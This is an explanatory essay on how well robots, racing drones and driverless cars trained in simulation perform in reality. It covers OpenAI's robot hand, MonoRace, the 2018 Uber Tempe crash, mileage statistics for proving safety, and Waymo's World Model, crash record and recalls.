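| Preparation | Average score |
|---|---|
| No measurement, no randomization | −771 |
| No measurement, randomization across the whole plausible range | −749 |
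| 5 measurement runs, no randomization | about −420 |
| 10 measurement runs, no randomization | −344 |
| 50 measurement runs, no randomization | −337 |

Ten runs closed nearly as much of the gap as fifty did. Without measurement, randomization barely helped, even when its range included the true pendulum, because a single policy meant to work on every plausible pendulum was mediocre on the true one. After any measurement, randomization made the results worse, and the widest setting lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

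The estimates did not have to be very accurate. After fifty runs, the average error in the estimated mass and length had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64, partly because sensor noise biased the fit.

Rizvi and Tomar chose conditions that favour measurement. Only two numbers were unknown, and both simulators used the same equations, so the right values would have made them match exactly. A real robot also has loose gears, delays and contact effects that the simulator may not be able to represent. Two earlier studies of such cases found that exact matching was not always best, and that pushing the simulated robot with random forces could compete with more elaborate methods. The policies with the widest randomization may also have needed more training than they got.

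The experiment therefore supports measuring whatever the simulator can represent and randomizing what remains uncertain. He and Xu recommend starting with the same two steps when a team has a simulator and little real data, then adding adaptation during operation as a third.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

In 2018, OpenAI tested the limits of randomization by having a robot hand with 24 joints turn a block in its palm, a task with many contacts that are hard to simulate. Each target specified which way the block's faces should point. When the hand reached one target, it received another, and it continued until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets.

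*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, OpenAI's paper on the project, describes a simulator that varied friction, masses, object sizes, motor strength, delays and the scene's appearance. The policy practised for the equivalent of about 100 years, which took 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics chips. Without this variation, a policy could master the simulated task in about three years of practice.

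In ten trials on the real hand, the randomized policy reached a median of 13 targets in a row, while a policy trained without randomization reached a median of 0. The extra century of practice made the hand work, but a gap remained. In simulation, the randomized policy reached a median of 50, the most a trial allowed.

A year later, OpenAI trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Automatic domain randomization replaced the ranges that engineers had set manually. It started with a single simulator and widened each range once the policy did well at the edge of that range, so training became harder as the policy improved. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

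An ordinary algorithm calculated which faces of the cube to turn to solve it, and the neural network only had to move the fingers. Computers had been able to solve the puzzle for decades, so planning was the easy part. The hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that needed 15 face turns, and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26.

These results also relied on a cube with sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the system estimated the angles from camera images instead, the rates fell to 20% and zero. Each rate comes from only ten trials, so the true values could be quite different.

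The hand also worked in some conditions it had not been trained on, such as wearing a rubber glove. Its network had a memory and appeared to use it to adapt. When the researchers erased the memory in the middle of a simulated run, the hand turned the cube more slowly for a while and then recovered.

### Drone racing

Drones offer a cleaner test because a drone in flight touches only air, and success can be measured with a stopwatch. In the first academic races, from 2016 to 2019, the top speed of autonomous drones rose from 0.6 to 2.5 metres per second, which was still much slower than human pilots.

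Researchers at the University of Zurich used reinforcement learning in simulation to train the control policy for Swift, a drone that reached about 22 metres per second. They then flew it on the real track, recorded its actual position with an external tracking system, and added the errors in its predicted motion and perception to the simulator. After more training in the corrected simulator, Swift raced three human champions in 2022. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, according to its creators' 2023 paper in *Nature*.

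The conditions favoured Swift in some ways. It flew indoors, in a hall where its engineers could measure its position precisely while they prepared it. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that raced without such help in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, using a single forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. The race organisers supplied the hardware and the hall, and prohibited precise measurement of the track.

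The drones had to complete two laps of a course with 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament and reached 28.2 metres per second (just over 100 km/h). Another entrant, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), reached 43.2 km/h in the main time trial and still earned podium places at the championship.

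MonoRace finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, and the fastest time by a human pilot in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. But the official results list no finishing time for any of the three champions in their heats against MonoRace, and none for either drone in the final, so the tournament tested whether a drone could stay in the air as well as how fast it flew.

The team had trained several policies, so it could choose between speed and safety on the day. The most reliable policy trained with nearly all of the drone's physical properties varying by 40% to 55%. It took about 23 seconds and succeeded on 88.4% of 43 flights. A policy that took about 17 seconds succeeded on five of seven. The fastest policy trained with less variation in some properties, down to 15%. The braking car involved the same trade-off, but a drone crash only damages parts that the team can replace.

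Finishing times in reality were close to the simulated average, but crash rates were harder to predict. Many crashes began with sensor errors that the simulator did not reproduce accurately. On sharp turns, for example, the acceleration exceeded the 16 g that the motion sensor could read, and the drone lost track of its position. The team fixed this by replacing those readings with accelerations calculated from a model of the drone.

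MonoRace also could not detect other drones. This made no difference when it raced the human champions, but when four autonomous drones flew together, it crashed into a slower one and came third.

The journal *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, points out that AI had mostly beaten people on its "home turf" of simulated and structured environments. A race track is still quite structured, since the gates have a known shape and don't move. MonoRace relied on both facts to work out its position.

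A newer contest removes some of this help. About 3,000 teams entered the AI Grand Prix, run by the American defence company Anduril, and fifteen got through two rounds in a simulator. In the semi-final in California, they flew identical real drones through gates whose exact positions they did not know in advance. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, a report for the Czech site Lupa.cz, writes that a team from Kazakhstan crashed its drone into the frame of the first gate at full speed. A Czech team's drone looked for one gate at a time and flew so carefully that one of its makers compared it to a robot vacuum cleaner. The team finished ninth and qualified for the final.

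### Why walking transfers better than folding

Training robots to walk has become one of the most reliable uses of simulation. By 2022, researchers could train thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal at once on a single graphics chip. A policy for flat ground took less than four minutes to train and one for rough ground took about twenty, and both worked on the real robot.

Walking and flying are well suited to simulation because the most important physics is that of the machine itself, which is fairly rigid and which engineers can weigh and measure. The controller can also correct small errors many times a second, and it has some room for error, since a foot can usually land a centimetre to one side without harm.

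Contact with objects leaves less room for error. A peg that is a millimetre out of place can jam, and contact forces change too suddenly for a simulator with coarse time steps to capture. These forces also depend on tiny surface details that standard robot description files don't record. A team can reuse measurements of its own robot for years, but it can't measure every mug and screw the robot will pick up.

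He and Xu find the widest gap with cloth, rope and other soft objects. In a 2018 study, a policy trained in randomized simulators succeeded about 90% of the time on its easiest task with real cloth, but about 40% of the time at folding the cloth diagonally and 47% at hanging it up. The policy had learned where to reach and roughly how to move, but not how the material would behave. A camera cannot see inside a crumpled towel, and a towel moves differently when damp.

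More randomization does not help much here, perhaps because no single way to fold suits both stiff and slippery cloth. The braking car could rely on one cautious policy because braking early is safe on every road. The better results with cloth came from changing what the robot took from simulation. One system learned in simulation to match points on a crumpled cloth with points on a flat one, and averaged 80% across ten real tasks. Another learned to fling a cloth open, then practised on real robots. These studies used different cloths and measures, so their success rates do not show which method is best.

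The visual difference between simulation and reality is less of an obstacle than it was. SplatSim reconstructs real scenes from photographs and uses the reconstructions to render the simulator's images. Policies trained in this simulator succeeded in 86% of real-world attempts, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

Homes combine these difficulties, since each has its own layout, lighting, furniture and clutter. Robots that tolerate one change at a time can fail when several occur together. One simulated robot learned to reach almost any point it was given in a building after 2.5 billion frames of practice, but the skill did not transfer to the real world. Later progress in navigation came from recordings that many different robots made in the real world.

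Variety matters more than quantity when a robot learns to handle objects. In one study, four people spent an afternoon collecting demonstrations in many different places, and the resulting policies, each limited to a narrow task, succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments. A more general system, π0.5, has cleaned for several minutes at a time in homes that were not in its training data. It learned from robot recordings and other data, including material from the web, so its success doesn't show that simulation alone can prepare a robot for a home.

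### Robots in late 2026

Factories are easier for robots than homes because the owner can keep the parts, lighting and layout the same. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This task is much closer to useful work than a robot hand handling a puzzle.

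A production line needs more than a 96% success rate, however. If a robot handled one part a minute, it would fail more than twice an hour, and somebody would have to notice and fix each failure. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure does. A part left in its box causes a delay of a few seconds, but a dropped part may stop the line.

In the Artificial Analysis test from the same month, the best language model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid in simulated surroundings. The test shows that a general-purpose model can learn to control a complicated body, but not how often it would succeed with real motors, friction and floors. The model scored lower on XDOF's real two-armed robots, but the tasks and bodies were different, so the two scores do not measure the gap between simulated and real performance.

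Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking how far a simulator can be trusted by comparing the scores of many policies in simulation and in reality. If the policies that score higher in simulation also score higher in reality, the correlation between the two sets of scores is close to 1, and engineers can use the simulator to choose between policies. If the correlation is close to 0, they can't use simulated scores to predict which policy will do better in reality, however good the average result is.

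Few results in the field have been tested this thoroughly. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on reusing skills or data in robots, 43 of them about moving from simulation to reality. In 34 of those 43, the experiment isolated the effect of the method from other changes, but only three also reported how much the results varied between repeated trials. He and Xu found no independent group that had repeated the same comparison for any of the 185 claims. One person did most of the grading, and the papers were a selection rather than a complete survey.

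## Why can a driverless car not learn by trial and error on public roads?

A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it does not know, which researchers call exploration. Without exploration, the system would repeat the best action it had found so far and never discover a better one. A bad experiment could only make AlphaGo Zero lose a game, but on a public road it can kill someone who had no part in the experiment. Nobody can undo that harm by restarting the run.

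### Why exploring safely is slow

A driverless car learning by trial and error might try turning left across oncoming traffic in a four-second gap, after always waiting for eight seconds before. The shorter gap saves time and nearly always works, because oncoming drivers slow down a little. If the turn causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts, the car would probably receive thousands of rewards before its first penalty, so training would at first make the dangerous turn more likely. One crash would also be too little data to estimate how often the turn causes one.

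Safe exploration means learning under a limit on harm, which applies during training as well as afterwards. A common way to write it is

max_θ J(θ), subject to C(θ) ≤ d

where J(θ) is again the policy's expected score. C(θ) is the harm the policy can be expected to cause, such as crashes per million turns, and d is the most that the designer will accept.

To respect the limit, the system has to estimate the risk of an action before trying it. It can do this reasonably well only for actions similar to those it already knows, so it has to move in small steps. Suppose engineers shorten the gap by half a second at a time and want 95% confidence at each step that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. Each step then requires about 30,000 turns without a crash, so the eight steps from an eight-second gap to a four-second gap require 240,000. The last step would probably still end in a crash, because 30,000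 turns with a four-second gap cause three crashes on average.

Near misses can speed up learning because oncoming drivers brake hard far more often than they crash, but engineers would need to know how many hard stops correspond to one collision. Caution also leaves gaps in what the system learns, because a car that never skids collects no recordings of skids and gets no practice at recovering from them.

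Developers therefore tend to keep trial and error in the simulator. Cars on the road record what happens. Engineers use the recordings to train and test the next version of the software, but they still have to find out whether that version is safe.

### How many miles would be enough?

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

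Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be no more than 5% for a car that is exactly as dangerous as human drivers:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) / F

Because F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is about 275 million miles. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, with a one in twenty chance of none.

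A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, 275 million miles takes five and a half quarters, or about 72 weeks. Waymo's running totals fit this pace. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, and the total was 271.3 million at the end of June.

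Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in July, but the test also requires that nobody died. Waymo reports fatal crashes only together with serious injuries, because it says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone.

A single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. Stronger claims require even more miles. The mileage in the last two rows of the table gives a fleet an 80% chance of passing the test if it is as much safer as claimed.

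| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time at 50 million miles a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human one, if nobody dies | 275 million | 72 weeks |
| The same, if one person dies | 435 million | 2.2 years |
| The death rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 44 years |
| Death rate below the human one, if it is really 50% lower | 1.7 billion | 8.5 years |
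| Death rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11.3 billion | 57 years |

Young (2020) objects in *Automated Driving System Safety* that the estimates in billions of miles rely on the bell curve (Gaussian distribution), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This does not affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above. It also matters little for the estimate of 11.3 billion miles, because the fleet would have had about 99 fatalities by then, enough for the bell curve to be reasonably accurate.

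The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more. The national death rate includes motorcyclists, who die about twenty times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and so raise the required mileage. A taxi fleet also drives on particular streets in particular cities, where the human death rate may be quite different from the national one.

Injuries are much easier to measure than deaths because they are about seventy times as common. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test requiring 275 million miles for deaths would require only 3.9 million for injuries, which Waymo's cars drive in about a week. A company can therefore find out fairly quickly whether its cars injure people less often than human drivers do, and Waymo's published record so far is much better than that of human drivers. A car that causes far fewer serious injuries probably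 also causes fewer deaths, but it might not if it had a rare fault that was usually fatal.

### Why new software reopens the question

The formula assumes that the risk is the same in every mile, but new software can change that risk. Retraining a neural network alters many of its parameters at once, so a fix for one situation can make the car worse in another.

Suppose a company with Waymo's mileage released new software every six weeks. Each version would cover about 23 million miles. Human drivers would drive that far without a death 78% of the time, and drivers three times as dangerous would do so 47% of the time. Six weeks without a death is therefore weak evidence that the new version is safe.

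Waymo combines the miles driven by all its releases in its published results, because dividing them would leave too few miles for each release. The combined record shows how well the whole series has done. The company tests each new release separately to decide whether it is fit for the road.

*Driving to Safety* does not count tests done before a car drives on public roads. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, says it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose earlier tests have left them 90% sure that a release is ten times as safe as a human driver, with a 10% chance that it is three times as dangerous as one. After 23 million miles without a death, they should be about 95% sure that it is the safer kind. Most of that confidence still comes from the earlier tests, so it depends on how good those tests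 were. The post accepts that strong claims about safety remain hard to prove.

### From the simulator to an empty driver's seat

Developers usually start in a simulator, where they can repeat a rare event, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, thousands of times with small changes. But these tests can't reveal a danger that nobody included in the simulator.

Tests on a closed track use real tyres, brakes and sensors, so engineers can measure the car's stopping distance on wet asphalt and check whether it detects a motorised dummy that moves into its path. However, staff choose every scenario in advance, and the dummy does not behave like a real pedestrian, who may hesitate, wave the car on or turn back halfway across.

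When a driverless car is tested on public roads, the people around it behave as they like, and a safety driver sits at the wheel to take over if necessary. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes Waymo's plan to enter the country by mapping a city's streets and running tests with specialist drivers. Such tests show how the car copes with real traffic, but they measure the car and the safety driver together. When the driver takes over, nobody finds out whether the car would have crashed. Engineers can replay the moment in a simulator, but the answer then depends on how the simulated road users behave.

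A driverless car has no human on board who is responsible for taking over, so its crash rate depends on the automated system and any remote staff who advise it. Companies limit the damage from an undiscovered fault by starting in a small area and then extending it. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that Waymo expanded its coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a week. Good results in one place do not guarantee good results in another. For example, the cities in Waymo's safety figures get no appreciable snow, so the figures don't show how its cars would drive in snow.

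### The death in Tempe

While a driverless car is unproven, its safety driver is the main protection for everyone else on the road. That protection failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the system detected. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h).

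| Seconds before impact | The system's classification | The path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
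| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The Uber car's sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, about 107 metres away. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met such people.

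When the system recognised the emergency, it waited for one second without braking or alerting the safety driver. Uber had programmed this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary stops. The system could then brake hard only if braking within set limits would prevent the collision completely. It would not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually.

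The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the one-second wait began. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. With μ = 0.92, the braking formula gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres from 43 miles per hour. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her even without the wait, but at a much lower speed than the actual 39 miles per hour.

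Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in automated mode, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

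That left the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for managing a predictable risk badly, since people who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars, and it rarely checked the videos from its driver-facing cameras. The agency also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

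Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to expect people to cross anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Engineers could have run a similar simulation before the crash if they had thought to include a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

### Can too much caution cost lives?

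Human drivers kill people every day, so people also die while a safer alternative is delayed. The NTSB told the US Senate in testimony about the crash that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, mostly in crashes linked to human error, and that automation could reduce the number significantly. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The company also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

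Suppose automated cars drove 300 billion miles a year, a tenth of all American miles. With human drivers, there would be about 3,270 deaths over that distance. If the cars had half the human death rate, each year of delay in reaching this scale would lead to about 1,600 more deaths. Cars with a death rate 50% above the human one would instead add about 1,600 deaths a year at this scale. RAND's comparison assumes that the cars are already safer, which is what a developer has to establish.

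If regulators required proof of a low death rate before allowing any driverless operation, it could never begin, because only a large fleet can drive enough miles to provide that proof. Expanding in steps is a better compromise. At the human rate, Waymo's 200 million miles a year would involve about two deaths, so an undiscovered fault would do limited harm at this scale, and evidence about injuries arrives within weeks. But the people exposed to the fault have not agreed to the experiment, no matter how many lives it may save later.

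The argument against delay also does little to excuse what happened in Tempe. A second person in the car, regular checks of the videos and a simulation with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would have cost some money but barely delayed the technology. The crash delayed it much more, because Uber kept its automated test cars off public roads for nine months, then restarted with a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour.

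## How well does practice in simulation prepare a driverless car for real roads?

Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers on the city streets where they have driven most, and their software has practised for many more miles in simulation than on roads. But the cars have driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. The school bus and freeway errors happened again after Waymo had installed fixes for them.

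### From replaying a drive to inventing one

The simplest driving simulator replays a recording. During a drive, the car stores data from its cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers later feed the recording to a new version of the software and check how it would have steered and braked. The perception gap is close to zero because the sensor data is real.

Replay stops working once the new software makes a different choice from the old one. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 15 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind it. The new software brakes for a shadow, slowing by 3 metres per second each second. The car behind is a recording, so it keeps its speed and hits the simulated car after 3.65 seconds (½ × 3 × 3.65² ≈ 20). A real driver would almost certainly have slowed down.

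Engineers therefore give the other road users their own policies. A basic policy keeps a set distance from the car in front, and a more realistic one is a neural network trained to imitate recorded drivers. The car behind now brakes too, but how hard depends on its policy.

When simulated road users can react, engineers can also alter a scenario. For example, they could turn one recording of a pedestrian stepping off a kerb into 210 tests by combining 21 starting times with ten walking speeds.

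In many of these tests, the simulated car goes somewhere the original car never went, so the simulator needs camera images from there. It can build a three-dimensional model of the street from the recorded images, but Waymo notes that such reconstructions break down when the new route differs too much from the recorded one. The simulator can instead generate the images.

### The Waymo World Model

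Waymo announced a simulator of this kind, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next from what has happened so far and the actions taken. In simplified form, it learns the probabilities

p(zₜ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

where z is again an observation and a is an action. An ordinary simulator first calculates the next state of the world and then works out what the sensors would report. A world model can go directly from one set of images to the next. Its physics is then implicit in millions of learned parameters, and an engineer can't look up the friction of the road and correct it.

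Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road recordings, so they have little basis for simulating events its cars have never encountered. Waymo then trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the form its own sensors would produce.

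Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can choose the car's actions, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can change the layout of the scene, including the traffic lights and the behavior of other road users. They can also use words to request a change, such as snow or nightfall, or an entirely new scene. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations.

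Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The company said its software had driven billions of miles in virtual worlds and nearly 200 million on real roads.

The announcement shows that the scenes look convincing, but it doesn't report how often the driving software makes the same decision in a generated scene as in the real one. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend comparing simulated and real results like this before trusting a simulator. There are hardly any real results to compare for a scene with an elephant on the road. The lidar data may be less reliable than the images in such scenes, since Genie 3's videos contain no laser measurements and Waymo's cars have presumably recorded few floods and no elephants. Waymo also acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations, and it developed a more efficient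 version of the model for them.

### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

The most careful independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies with automated cars must send these reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

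During those years the companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report it even then. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the unreported share at around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries.

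Teoh and colleagues therefore had to filter the reports. They started with 1,692 records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving, and two more that lacked a usable description.

For each of the remaining 736, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. Any crash that set off an airbag counted automatically. At least two researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They counted both the 80 crashes they classified as reportable and the 79 they classified as possibly reportable. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car in driverless operation.

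| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, and people had driven about 222 billion miles in the same areas and years. The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city gives a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities makes little difference.

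The filter affects the result much more. Only 25 of the 64 crashes were clearly reportable, and counting just those would put Waymo's crash rate 88% below that of human drivers. Counting all 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in the filtered sample would put it 83% above, although most of these were trivial bumps.

Some of the reports mention police involvement, which provides a partial check on the researchers' judgement. Police are mentioned for 68% of the crashes classified as reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. If those shares apply to Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes. That rate would still be 59% below the human rate, so the conclusion doesn't depend on exactly how the researchers classified each crash.

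The Austin result is too imprecise to show whether Waymo's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Two crashes in about 560,000 miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The study also does not cover freeways, which Waymo's cars did not yet use without a driver, and the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures as well.

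No one died in a crash involving the automated cars, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash over the same distance. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The results apply only to Waymo. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 41 driverless crashes that passed the same filter. It had not published its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate.

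It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of Waymo's result is due to simulation, because they measure the combined effect of simulated practice, road testing, detailed maps and remote staff. The data also end more than a year before Waymo announced its World Model, so they are evidence about older methods. Calculating the performance gap would also require the crash rate of the same software in simulation. But Waymo probably would not have released software that crashed often in its own tests, so a good record on these streets suggests that the gap there is small.

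### Why Waymo's own figures look better

Waymo reports that over 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025, its cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 83% fewer that set off an airbag, and 82% fewer with any injury. In the later update that Alvarez reported, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was 94%.

These numbers are higher than 68% mainly because they leave out minor crashes, which careful driving can do less to prevent. The Waymo car was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted. The two sources almost agree on crashes with injuries, though they used different methods.

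| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cities, IIHS, through 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| All cities, Waymo, through 2025 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% lower |
| San Francisco, IIHS, through 2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco, Waymo, through 2025 | 0.77 | 7.47 | 90% lower |

Waymo counts every reported injury to anyone in a crash with its cars, while IIHS leaves out injuries too slight for a police report. Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Across all cities, these choices make the rates for Waymo and human drivers both about two and a half times as high, so the percentage difference between them hardly changes.

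The rate Waymo used for human drivers in San Francisco is nearly six times the one IIHS used, largely because IIHS averaged over the wider urban area and Waymo over the busier streets that its taxis serve. Waymo's comparison is closer to the driving its cars do, but it relies on a model of how risk varies from street to street. The reduction relative to human drivers is large with either method.

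Some of the difference in both sources comes from cars with nobody inside, which leave fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's 64 crashes were empty. The poor result for Austin in the IIHS table was probably chance. With the extra year of data, which runs to the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 10.7 million miles there and had 80% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's human benchmark.

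### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, two months after Waymo showed its simulated flood, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, then continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt.

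The February demonstration showed that the model could generate a flooded street, but Waymo did not say that it had tested its driving software there. The demonstration is therefore not evidence that the car had practised for a flood in simulation and then failed in a real one. A cul-de-sac under still water also poses a different problem from a fast road, and the defect that Waymo later described was specific to higher-speed roads.

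More realistic images might not have helped, because the car had already detected the water but kept going. To learn to stop, a policy needs a simulator in which driving on goes badly when the water is too deep. Cameras and lidar mostly register the surface of the water, not its depth. A car with a mass of 2,200 kilograms and a floor area of 9 square metres floats when the water is about 24 centimetres above its underside, provided none gets in, because it then displaces 2.2 cubic metres of water. The tyres lose their grip before that, since the water is already carrying part of the car's weight. A world model that has learned from videos might show the car driving through safely, even in images that look entirely realistic.

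Stopping is also risky, because a stationary car on a fast road can be hit from behind. Engineers have to decide how much water is too much when the car can't measure it.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. In the United States a recall can consist of new software or new operating rules, and since Waymo owns all of its cars, no customer had to bring one in. On the day of the incident, the company had already stopped its cars, as an interim measure, from driving when and where fast roads were more likely to flood. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy. In May the company was still developing one, and it is unclear whether it has since done so.

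### Around schools

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. A simulator with perfect physics would not prepare a car for this unless somebody had also programmed in the rule, because extending the bus's stop arm does not change the physics of driving past it.

Waymo's software included the rule about stopping for school buses, as well as a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 the company released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives September 22 as the date of the first known case. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and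 tested a correction. They installed it in all affected cars between November 5 and 17, and the company formally recalled the 3,067 vehicles in December. The fault had led to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued, and the Austin school district had counted 19 by late November. Five came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo said updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have received the new software yet. But Austin officials pointed to at least three cases after November 17, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

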